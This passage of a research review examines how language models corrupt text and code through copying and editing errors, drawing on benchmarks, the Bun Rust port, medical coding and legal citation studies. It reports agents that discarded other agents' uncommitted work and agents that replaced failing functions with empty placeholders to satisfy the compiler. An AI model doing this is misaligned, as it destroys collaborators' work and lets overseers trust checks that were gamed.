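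Of the 20 search-and-replace edits that failed in nwyin's test, about 11 searched for text the model had invented and about eight had line numbers mixed into the search text. Only one failed because of spaces at the end of a line. The harness could ignore small spacing differences, but this never made a failing edit succeed. These results don't necessarily conflict with Sweep's, because nwyin's tasks needed only a small change to existing code. Sweep's problem arises when an editor reformats code an agent has written and the agent then returns to it.

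### Editing by program structure

An agent can avoid copying old text by naming the part of the program to change. In *CODESTRUCT*, a system from Amazon's cloud division, a model can specify the method `load` in the class `User`, wherever it is in the file. The software parses the file into a tree of functions, classes and statements, finds the right branch, replaces it and adjusts the indentation. The software rejects the edit if the result is not valid code. The class name also helps to avoid the mix-ups Althoubi observed between functions with the same name.

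Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, compared this with ordinary text editing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from Python projects:

| Model | Solved, text | Solved, structure | Failed edits per task, text | Failed edits per task, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | 0.91 | 1.09 |
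| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 61.2% | 66.2% | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | 14.2 | 12.0 |

With CODESTRUCT, GPT-5 made 88 percent fewer failed edits but solved only six more tasks out of 500. Strong models evidently recover from most failed edits, so the main benefit for them is lower cost, which fell by 19.5 percent for GPT-5. The small model GPT-5-nano gained far more. Its runs that ended without a usable change fell from 233 out of 500 with text editing to 36 with CODESTRUCT. It made more failed edits than with text editing because it continued editing after failures instead of stopping.

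The comparison changes both how the model reads code and how it edits it. When Kim and colleagues removed only the editing tool, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 62.0 to 60.6 percent and its cost rose by 38.7 percent. Removing only the reading tool lowered the score to 56.8 percent, so much of the gain comes from finding the right code faster.

The check for valid code covers only errors that a parser would catch anyway. CODESTRUCT would accept `DAY = 84600` without complaint.

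### Harmless changes that alter the answer

Small differences in the code a model reads can also affect what it writes. In Python, `math.factorial` and `math. factorial` mean the same thing, but the extra space changes the tokens. One tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, but splits `. factorial` into a dot and the whole word. In one example from *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), adding this space changed a model's translation of a program from wrong to correct.

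One study tested nine models on fixing, summarizing and translating Java and Python programs. It used 24 rules that each changed only the spacing or the naming style, for example from `sortedList` to `sorted_list`, so the program still did the same thing. The models always chose the most likely token, so random choice could not have caused any difference.

The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switched between a right and a wrong answer for an average of 6.09 percent of the programs that a rule had changed. The highest rate for a single rule was 60 percent, but a rule that affects only a few programs can easily produce an extreme result.

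The switches between right and wrong answers went in both directions and largely canceled out. Adding a space after every operator in the Java programs changed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy from 70.4 to 70.3 percent, but the same change lowered Llama 3 8B's from 43.2 to 34.9 percent. For users, the main effect is unpredictability, since reformatting a file may fix one answer and break another.

Tokenization is probably part of the cause. Under the naming rules, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers switched 10.6 percent of the time when a rule changed how a name split into tokens, and 6.6 percent of the time when the split stayed the same. The second figure is well above zero, so something else must contribute. Unusual formatting is also rare in training data. On GitHub, Li and colleagues found the Java form `( )` only about once for every 700 cases of `()`. The models they tested are several generations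 old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on current ones.

### What the checks caught in the Bun port

Models that often make character-level errors should do badly at rewriting a very large program. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once, and added about a million lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is a company's account of its own product, since Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, but it describes the mistakes with unusual openness.

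Two minutes into the main run, some agents used commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes in files other agents were working on. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents across four separate copies of the project.

The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Many came from splitting the program into about 100 parts and from functions that were still missing, so the total is not a count of typing mistakes. Some agents removed errors by replacing the affected functions with empty placeholders. The compiler accepted these, so Sumner had to change the instructions.

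Bun's tests were especially useful because they were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. They make more than a million checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and eventually every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

Two other copies of the model reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the first model's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Among other things, they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

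Even so, 19 known errors got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Three of them show what the checks missed:

- **A wrong constant.** The original program stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the new one used 64. This lowered the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. A comment in the code described the 64 as a temporary value, so the model had not miscopied the number, but the effect was the same.
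- **A stray letter.** The update command displayed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. The extra r came from `<r>`, a marker that resets the text color. The new version processed the markers after inserting the name, and a backslash in front of the marker made it print the r as text. As with the changed shell commands, the fault lay in the order in which software interpreted special characters.
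- **The same text with a different meaning.** One line both checked a result and updated a list. Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive, so the list was no longer updated. The development version worked correctly.

Sumner attributes most of the 19 errors to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. None of the errors he describes in detail is a simple typing mistake. This is good evidence that a strong model with a compiler, thorough tests and reviewers can write a million lines with very few harmful character errors. It is weaker evidence about the model alone, because nobody counted the slips that the checks removed.

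The new version has also been used heavily. Claude Code has included it since June 17, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy on his computer. Heavy use exposes errors that crash a program or print a stray letter, but it is much less likely to expose a time limit that is half an hour too short. Most software also has far fewer tests than Bun.

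## Documents and data records edited many times

A compiler rejects a program with a missing bracket, but no similar check runs on a recipe or a list of donors. If someone asks a chatbot to correct one date in a 4,000-token document and return the whole text, the model has to copy nearly all 4,000 tokens. The risk of errors in the unchanged lines is the same as when a model rewrites a whole file of code.

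Each edit starts from the previous edit's output. If a model writes 48.50 for 84.50 in the first edit, the mistake will remain even if all later copying is perfect. Over twenty edits, about 80,000 tokens are copied, but the user has probably checked only the twenty places that were supposed to change.

Some lines must change even though the user never mentions them, such as the total below a corrected amount. Leaving the old total in place is as much an error as altering an unrelated line. *EditPropBench* (2026), a test of edits to scientific manuscripts, therefore sorts sentences into those that state the edited fact, those that depend on it, and those that must stay as they are.

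### A round trip through a ledger

Measuring this damage requires a correct version for comparison, and writing one by hand for every edit is expensive. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this problem by using edits that can be undone. In their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, a model edits a document and then, in a new session, is instructed to reverse the edit. If it makes both edits correctly, the result matches the original document. Each round trip counts as two interactions.

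One of their documents is the ledger of a non-profit organization. The model has to split it into a separate file for each type of expense, then merge the files in order of date. Here is a smaller ledger for the same task:

| Order | Date | Item | Type | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Pizza | Food | 84.50 |
| 2 | 5 March | Train tickets | Travel | 46.00 |
| 3 | 5 March | Stickers | Supplies | 19.75 |
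| 4 | 9 March | Coffee | Food | 12.30 |

The split puts the pizza and the coffee in one file and each of the other two entries in its own file. Suppose the model writes 48.50 for the pizza instead of 84.50. In the new session, it merges the files, copies every amount correctly and returns the four entries in the right order. The ledger looks fine, but its total has fallen from 162.55 to 126.55.

The "Order" column is needed because two entries have the same date, and without it no model could determine which came first. Laban and colleagues included this kind of record-keeping in their instructions for splitting and merging.

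A separate program for each field scores the result by breaking the document into its parts and comparing them. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

A model could get a perfect score by changing nothing, so Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 individual edits. It judged that the models had attempted 93.8 percent of them at least in part, and had done only some of the work in 16.7 percent. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be a little too high.

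### Scores after 20 interactions

The benchmark covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and textile patterns. It has 310 work environments, each built around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it doesn't need for the task. In the main test, 19 models made ten round trips per environment without tools, returning complete files each time. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

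| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25 percent, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A short trial is a poor guide to the outcome, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20.

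Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models were ready (17 of 19). The 98 percent threshold is looser than exact match. A ledger with 200 equally weighted entries could have four that are completely wrong and still meet it.

In a separate test with documents from five fields, GPT-5.4 scored lower on longer documents, and the gap widened as the interactions continued. After two interactions, it scored 97.3 percent on 1,000-token documents and 90.1 percent on 10,000-token documents. After 20, it scored 91.4 and 59.9 percent. The figures in between are noisy because the test used only five documents of each size, but the overall trend is clear.

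The unneeded documents also did more harm as interactions accumulated. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 percent and was still declining.

The variety of the edits mattered more than their number. In a comparison that used one environment per field, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1 percent of the content when it made the same round trip ten times, but 66.9 percent when the tasks alternated. Models seem to make different mistakes with each new kind of edit. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so the main test repeated some of them, and models might lose more content in a workflow with 20 different edits.

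### How much of the loss is character damage?

A lost paragraph and a wrong digit both lower the score, and Laban and colleagues don't count character-level errors separately. In 38 of the fields, they do separate missing content from wrong content by counting items such as ledger entries. For example, if a ledger of 40 entries comes back with 38 and a score of 80 percent, the two missing entries account for 5 points of the loss and wrong content accounts for the other 15.

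By this measure, missing content explained 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the weakest models, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models therefore return documents of about the right length with wrong content, which is harder to notice. But "wrong content" also includes invented entries, bad arithmetic and sections in the wrong order. If a model drops two entries and invents two others, the measure counts no missing content.

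Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures caused more than 80 percent of the total loss for every model. They occurred in 38.1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55.2 percent of GPT-5.4's. Smaller drops added up to an average of only 3.0 points per run for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.3 for GPT-5.4.

An isolated wrong digit usually causes one of these smaller drops, so most of the headline 25 percent is not character damage. However, a wrong separator can make a whole section unreadable to the scoring program and lower the score by far more than 10 points. Some of the programs also ignore differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters, so character errors of those kinds do not lower the score.

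In about 15,000 single round trips, GPT-5.2 scored lower on tasks that involved splitting and merging or classifying items, and slightly higher on tasks that involved manipulating strings. These correlations were all weaker than 0.1, so each type of operation explains very little of the variation in scores on its own.

### Tools, objections and newer models

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python, and all four did worse than without the tools. The average loss grew by 6 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent. This happened even though an agent with these tools could avoid much of the copying by changing only the lines that needed it, and could leave unneeded documents unopened.

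In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Willison was suspicious of this result. He argued that an agent that reads a file and then writes it out again is still copying the whole text, which experienced users already avoid. GPT-5.4 rewrote files this way in 49 percent of its edits, used code in 45 percent and combined the two in the rest. GPT-4.1 used code alone in only 10 percent of its edits. The harness also had no search-and-replace tool, which most coding agents have.

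Such a tool would have been of limited help, because splitting a ledger by type of expense moves every line. Laban and colleagues also left out tasks that a short program could finish. Their result is good evidence that giving a model a few tools doesn't make restructuring safe, but we can infer little from it about agents that make small, targeted changes.

The researchers have since made a similar point. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and its harness as unrepresentative of commercial products. It argues that such products can reduce the damage with checks and specialized tools, but gives no measurements of this. It reports an average loss of less than 1 percent in Python.

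The models in the test are no longer the strongest available, and current models probably score higher than the table shows. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 percent with GPT-4o to 71.5 percent with GPT-5.4, and the versions tested were released 16 months apart. The finding that losses grow with length and with the number of edits is more likely to last than any of the percentages.

### Small edits and shared documents

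An agent asked to change one thing in a document sometimes changes other parts too. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on correcting the formatting of a single object, such as a picture or a table, in real Word documents. The agents could use Word's own programming interface, so they didn't need to retype the text. In the version of the task where the agent had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left everything else that the researchers checked unchanged in 89.6 percent of documents. If every edit had the same, independent chance of causing a side effect, only about one document in nine would get through 20 such edits without one.

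Across the agents, these side effects included altered text, formatting that spread to other objects, and changes to the document's structure. Some agents also unpacked the Word file and edited the code inside it. This can leave mismatched references in the file, and Word then either cannot open it or discards the change without warning.

People also make mistakes in this work. When the instructions listed every change, nine human annotators set 85.1 percent of the properties correctly but got everything right in 50.0 percent of the tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 set 82.3 percent of the properties correctly and got everything right in 62.9 percent of the tasks. The annotators mostly made the changes correctly but overlooked some.

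When several people share a document, writing back the whole file can also erase a colleague's work, as in the earlier example of the delivery prices. Version-control software such as Git prevents some of these losses by merging both sets of changes. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this protection on 30 tasks in LaTeX, a text format for scientific papers. They planted faults, such as a deleted citation, before the agent's edit was final. Git merged 176 of 180 edits without a conflict, and 123 of the planted faults ended up in the saved documents. Git checks whether two sets of changes overlap, but it has no information about which changes the user asked for.

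Chen and colleagues' system limits which files an edit may touch and how many lines it may change, and lists phrases that must remain. For a new title, for example, an edit could change at most two lines. With these limits, no planted fault got through in 360 runs, and the agents completed 87 percent of the tasks. Replacing the whole file succeeded in only 8 of 179 runs. The tests used small models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the researchers planted the faults, the results compare safeguards but don't show how often agents cause such faults.

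Rewording the rest of a text makes a small change in meaning much harder for a language model to detect. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), researchers changed one expression of certainty, frequency or precision in each passage and asked a language model whether the meaning was the same. The model wrongly said yes for 34 of 76 passages with no other changes, and for 61 of 77 whose other sentences had been reworded. A checklist of things to compare reduced these errors to 19 of 80. Such changes also build up over repeated edits. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models rewrote their own output five times, and the stated certainty drifted further from the original.

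Telling a model to limit its edits helps to some extent. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that open models made fewer unnecessary changes to code when the prompt told them to preserve the rest of the code.

### Wrong values in tables

In a table, a wrong value usually looks as plausible as the right one. These are common ways for values to change when a model or a program extracts, cleans or converts data:

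| Source | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `00731` | `731` | Software read a code as a number |
| `03/04/2026`, meaning 3 April | `2026-03-04` | The day and the month changed places |
| `1.250`, German for 1,250 | `1.25` | The dot became a decimal point |
| `Jon Smith` and `John Smith` | `John Smith` | A cleaning step removed a supposed duplicate |
| `Lee,,Boston` | `Lee,Boston` | An empty phone field vanished, and the city moved into its column |

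Whether anyone notices the error depends partly on the value. Swapping the day and month gives a different valid date for 132 days of the year, those where the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. Swapping them in 25 April gives no valid date, so the software may report an error. It may also read that date correctly without warning, which leaves the column with two different date conventions.

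A column shift is usually easier to catch when it comes from an extra comma than from a lost one. By default, pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, stops with an error when a row is too long, but it fills a row that is too short with blanks and reports no error.

Having the model write a program instead of retyping the table prevents scattered copying errors, but the program's default settings can cause other errors. Pandas reads a column of digits as numbers unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so 00731 becomes 731. This happens in every row, so someone who spots one case can fix them all, whereas a model that retypes the table might get 00731 right in one row and wrong in the next.

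Retyping a document can introduce errors even when its layout is regular. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 91.5 percent on structured records such as ledgers, compared with 95.6 percent on code and configuration files and 97.3 percent on scientific and engineering documents. Documents with many repeated phrases scored slightly higher than others, although Wen and colleagues found that repetition makes copying harder. These findings may not conflict, because the repeated phrases in a ledger are mostly labels, and the differing values between them give the model plenty of context for finding its place.

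### One wrong key, two people's records

The most serious value to get wrong is often a key, the value that links a row in one table to a row in another. Say a company keeps its staff list in one table, and a model extracts bank details from scanned forms into a second. Ana's number is 4719 and Ben's is 4791. On Ana's form, the model swaps the last two digits:

| Staff list | | Extracted forms | |
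|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | **Name** | **Number** | **Account ending** |
| 4719 | Ana | 4791 (should be 4719) | 2206 |
| 4791 | Ben | 4791 | 8835 |

The payroll program joins the tables by matching the numbers and keeps only the rows that match:

| Number | Name | Account ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4791 | Ben | 2206 |
| 4791 | Ben | 8835 |

There were two employees and two forms, and the result has two rows, so counting the rows reveals no error. But Ana is missing from the result, and Ben is due two salaries, one of which will go to Ana's account. The program gives no error message because it followed its instructions.

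A rule that each staff number may appear only once among the forms would make this failure visible, but only if Ben had already sent in his form. Otherwise, 4791 would appear once, and Ben's salary would go to Ana's account. A join that keeps every employee would show Ana with a blank account, but somebody would have to look for the blank and ask why it was there.

The way a company assigns employee numbers affects how often a wrong key belongs to someone else. If 1,000 employees have the numbers 4000 to 4999, any error in the last three digits points to another real employee. If they had random ten-digit numbers, about one wrong number in ten million would match a colleague's, so nearly every error would show up as a record without a match.

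## Medical and legal text

Medicine and law depend on strings such as drug names, diagnosis codes and case numbers. Like the wrong staff number in the payroll example, a wrong string can do damage by matching a real drug, diagnosis or case. Researchers have counted errors in transcripts, medical codes and legal citations, but they usually count whole words or whole codes, so finding the single-character errors among the larger mistakes takes some care.

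### Drug names

Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine and hydralazine lowers blood pressure, but only three of the eleven letters in their names differ. Vincristine and vinblastine, two cancer drugs with different usual doses, also differ in three letters. Two extra letters turn prednisone into prednisolone. If a model writes one of these names for the other, a spelling checker accepts it, because both are real drugs. "Hydroxzine" is a safer mistake because no drug has that name, so a pharmacist can spot the error and will probably work out what the doctor meant.

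Finding misspelled names is harder than it sounds, because new drugs keep appearing and a checker has to tell an unknown name from a wrong one. Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained two small models on a standard list of drug names with artificial typos added. They then tested them on names from nursing-home records, which contained real misspellings such as "Zorfan" for Zofran and "simethacone" for simethicone. These are the results for 1,922 names that were not in the training list:

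| Method | Misspelled names caught | Correct names wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 99.6% | 70% |
| BERTDrug, reads pieces of words | 71% | 28% |
| CharBERTDrug, reads letters | 78% | 30% |

The dictionary caught nearly all the misspelled names because it rejects any name it doesn't contain, including those of most new drugs. If a hospital used it, staff would soon start clicking past the warnings. The two models flagged far fewer correct names but missed more than a fifth of the misspelled ones. All the methods had trouble with brand names, since even a correct name like Veozah looks like a typo.

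Lu and colleagues also tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at temperature zero. It did worse than the specialized models on 2,000 names from the standard list, half of which had artificial typos. It did better than them on most measures for 200 names from the nursing homes. The second sample is small, and GPT-4o may have seen many of the names in training.

In the records, people misspelled 799 of 1,665 rarely used drug names. None of the 2,138 common names were misspelled, apart from nine that were nonstandard or unclear. These figures count different spellings, not prescriptions, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate per entry.

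All these methods check a name by itself. If a record lists hydralazine for a patient who needs hydroxyzine, they would all miss the error, because detecting it requires information about the patient.

### Doses

Suppose a doctor prescribes paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg. The dose is 12 × 15 = 180 mg. The syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml, or 24 mg per ml, so the child needs 180 ÷ 24 = 7.5 ml. If a model drops the decimal point while rewriting the instructions for the parents, the volume becomes 75 ml. That volume contains 1,800 mg, or 150 mg per kilogram, ten times the intended dose.

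A lost or added zero has the same effect, and a letter missing from the unit can be worse:

| Intended | Written | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mg | 10 mg | ten times too much |
| .5 mg | 5 mg | ten times too much |
| 100 mg | 10 mg | a tenth of the dose |
| 50 mcg (micrograms) | 50 mg | a thousand times too much |

Under safe prescribing rules, doctors should write 1 mg instead of 1.0 mg, and 0.5 mg instead of .5 mg. The rules exist because people overlook decimal points, but they should also help when a language model copies the text. The model can't drop a decimal point from "1 mg", and dropping the one in "0.5 mg" gives "05 mg", which looks odd enough to make someone check.

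Stating the dose in both milligrams and millilitres also helps, because the reader can then use the label on the bottle to see that 75 ml doesn't match 180 mg. The parents in this example would probably hesitate anyway, because 75 ml is fifteen 5 ml spoonfuls, but a tenfold error in an injection may still fit in one syringe.

### Transcripts of visits

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a visit and drafts the notes, so an error can enter the record before anyone has typed a word. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, measured such errors in 12 practice visits, in which medical students examined people trained to play a patient. They tested a single system, Google's NotebookLM, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time (May and June 2025), and left its settings unchanged. The visits averaged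 14 minutes and 2,226 words:

| Error | Average per visit | Share of words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 51 | 2.3% |
| Wrong words | 22 | 1.0% |
| Added words | 9 | 0.4% |
| Words given to the wrong speaker | 48 | 2.2% |

Most of these errors were harmless, but an average of 19 per visit changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Medical terms accounted for about 15 percent of the word errors and 42 percent of the errors that changed the meaning. The affected terms included the drug names lisinopril and atorvastatin. Nolan and Burke told the model which terms to expect, but this made no difference.

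Actors also re-enacted six of the visits with a better microphone. Missing and wrong words together fell from 71 to 23 per visit, and errors that changed the meaning fell from 19 to 10. Nearly all the improvement was in missing words, which fell from 56 to 8. By subtraction, wrong words stayed at about 15. The microphone may not explain all of the improvement, because the actors followed a script and, unlike the original speakers, didn't talk over each other.

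These are word errors, and many of them probably came from the audio rather than from tokens or spelling. The study doesn't show how many of the wrong words were one letter away from the right one, and it has no human error rate for comparison. A doctor prepared the correct transcripts by listening to each recording at least three times, and a second doctor checked them, which is far more care than a busy clinic could take. In a small trial on two of the visits, the system got 4.0 percent of the words wrong, compared with 10.4 percent for AssemblyAI and 18.5 percent for Otter.ai.

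Tenfold overdoses were a known danger in hospitals long before language models. A model could plausibly cause one by dropping a decimal point, since models make copying errors in other kinds of text, but neither Nolan and Burke nor Lu and colleagues measured wrong doses or followed an error through to a patient.

### One character from another valid code

Hospitals, dentists and insurers record diagnoses and treatments as short codes. In ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, E11.9 is type 2 diabetes without complications and E10.9 is type 1. American dentists bill a root canal on a front tooth as D3310 and one on a molar as D3330. In ICPC-2, a classification for primary care, K01 is pain from the heart and R01 is pain from the airways.

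Errors in short codes are hard to detect because they often produce another valid code. An ICPC-2 code has a letter for one of 17 chapters, followed by two digits. This allows 1,700 codes, of which about 1,300 are in use, so changing one digit of a valid code gives another valid code roughly three times in four. None of the three systems has a check digit that would expose the change.

When a medical code doesn't exist, the error is usually caught because the insurer's software rejects the claim. A wrong code that is valid can go unnoticed and lead to the wrong payment, or record a disease that the patient doesn't have.

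### Choosing a code and writing it

A model that writes K01 for a cough-related pain may have misinterpreted the patient's complaint, or it may have selected R01 and then written the wrong letter. A better copying method fixes only the second problem.

*Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write the correct ICD-10 code when given its official description. Three small Llama models wrote the exact code less than 1 percent of the time, and GPT-4o mini did so 3.35 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on all 74,260 codes and their descriptions. Exact matches rose to more than 97 percent for every model.

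That is a good result, but it tests memory, because the models had seen the same descriptions in training. On real hospital notes, the newly trained Llama models got almost nothing right. After a second round of training on messier text, the smallest Llama model's first code was exactly right 69.2 percent of the time. The code's first three characters, which give the general category, were right 87.2 percent of the time.

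So 397 of the 681 wrong codes began correctly and went wrong later. By edit distance many of them would look like typing errors. They probably aren't, because the later characters of an ICD-10 code give details of the disease, and a model that misjudges a detail will produce the same pattern. The researchers reviewed 535 wrong codes from 200 notes and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
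| Nothing in the note supported the code | 42% |
| The note lacked the evidence needed for the diagnosis | 38% |
| The code broke a coding rule | 12% |
| The model misread the context, such as a past cancer coded as current | 8% |

All four are wrong choices. In the tests on descriptions, the researchers did count "character errors", such as swapped digits, as a separate group, and these became rarer in GPT-4o mini with training. The groups aren't fully separate, though, because a swapped digit can also produce a code that doesn't exist, which they counted as another type of error.

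A model doesn't have to memorize the codes if the software looks them up first. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, gave 33 models a short clinical expression in Portuguese and a list of search results, each with its ICPC-2 code. The models had to pick the best code or none. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model picks a wrong code or misses a right one. GPT-4o scored 0.43 from memory and at least 0.69 with the search results. The best model, a preview of GPT-4.5, scored 0.87.

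Most models invented almost no codes when the prompt included search results. De Almeida and colleagues suspect that the search results were the reason, but they did not test this. Much of the improvement in the score came from the search engine, since always taking its first result would have scored 0.80. The experiment was small, with 437 expressions and one run per model at a temperature of zero or close to it.

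The errors that remained were mostly poor choices. In 49 percent of the wrong answers the researchers analyzed, the list contained a correct code but the model picked another. In 35 percent, the expression was too vague for any code, but the model chose one anyway. In the other 16 percent, the search had missed the right code. A list of valid codes therefore does much more to prevent made-up codes than to prevent poor choices.

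Models can also add wrong codes to a correct one. In Annareddy, Noori and colleagues' *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding* (2026), GPT-4o mini correctly coded a cleaning as D1110, then added SNODENT-SND-EXM-000, a label from a system for diagnoses, which doesn't belong on a bill. A small fine-tuned model answered D1790, D1110 and D1990 for another cleaning. The first and last look like damaged copies of D1110, but the model may have invented them, since it also wrote the correct code. Another model produced CDT-T1234, although dental procedure codes start with D.

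The notes in this study were artificial, and only ten codes were correct answers anywhere in the data, yet one fine-tuned model used 42. The sample notes that Annareddy and colleagues print already contain the right code, so the models only had to find and copy it. This makes the added codes more striking, but it also makes the high scores weak evidence of how well the models would handle notes in which a dentist only describes the work. An older type of neural network could choose only among the ten codes, so it invented none, though it sometimes left out a correct one.

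People also make many mistakes in medical coding. Hou, Liu and colleagues cite human error rates of up to 20 percent. De Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which 23 clinicians entered codes for simulated patients, and only about half the codes were appropriate. Both figures include poor choices as well as slips, and the tasks differ from those given to the models, so the figures don't show whether people or models are more accurate.

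### Numbers, dates and defined terms in law

American lawyers cite a court decision by the volume and page where it is printed. The citation "276 F.3d 659" refers to the decision that starts on page 659 of volume 276 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. A single wrong token can change all three digits of the volume number, whereas a human typist usually mistypes one digit at a time.

Here are some small changes with large effects:

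| Intended | Written | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 276 F.3d 659 | 216 F.3d 659 | The citation leads to a different volume |
| Rule 12(b)(6) | Rule 12(b)(1) | The motion to dismiss relies on a different ground |
| by 14 June | by 4 June | The deadline moves ten days earlier |
| shall not assign | shall now assign | A ban turns into a duty |
| Affiliate | affiliate | The word may fall outside the contract's definition |

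The first error is a real one made by a person. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describe how an AI agent found it in a brief written before lawyers used language models. The agent found more than ten such errors in old briefs, including a quotation with "jurisdiction over" where the original has "jurisdiction of". The article doesn't give the total number of citations checked, so it doesn't provide a human error rate to compare with the models'.

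The other four rows are only plausible. Such errors may go unnoticed in a contract because nobody may read a clause closely until there is a dispute about it. A wrong section number is easy to look up, but a defined term written without its capital letter is harder to notice because the sentence still reads correctly.

In a related study, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. The share of false citations fell from about 25 percent with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent with the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1.

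A citation counted as false if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its number. One answer gave 995 F.2d 348 as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but that number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The model could have invented the pairing, or it could have given the right case name and miswritten the number. The 6.57 percent includes both kinds of error, so it is an upper limit on miswritten numbers in those citations. It doesn't cover wrong page references within a case or altered quotations.

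### False quotations and invented cases

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about false material from AI. It had 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Charlotin records invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases separately, which shows that invented cases are only part of the problem.

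He counts ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first drew wide attention. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* counts 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case.

A lawyer can face consequences for a false quotation even without citing an invented case. Charlotin lists only one error, a false quotation, for *LaRoche v. Sterett*, a Vermont case from November 2025. The court made the lawyer file its order in every other case the lawyer had pending in the state's superior court.

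*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a news report, describes a lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the draft and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. It isn't clear whether Claude left old errors in place or added new ones.

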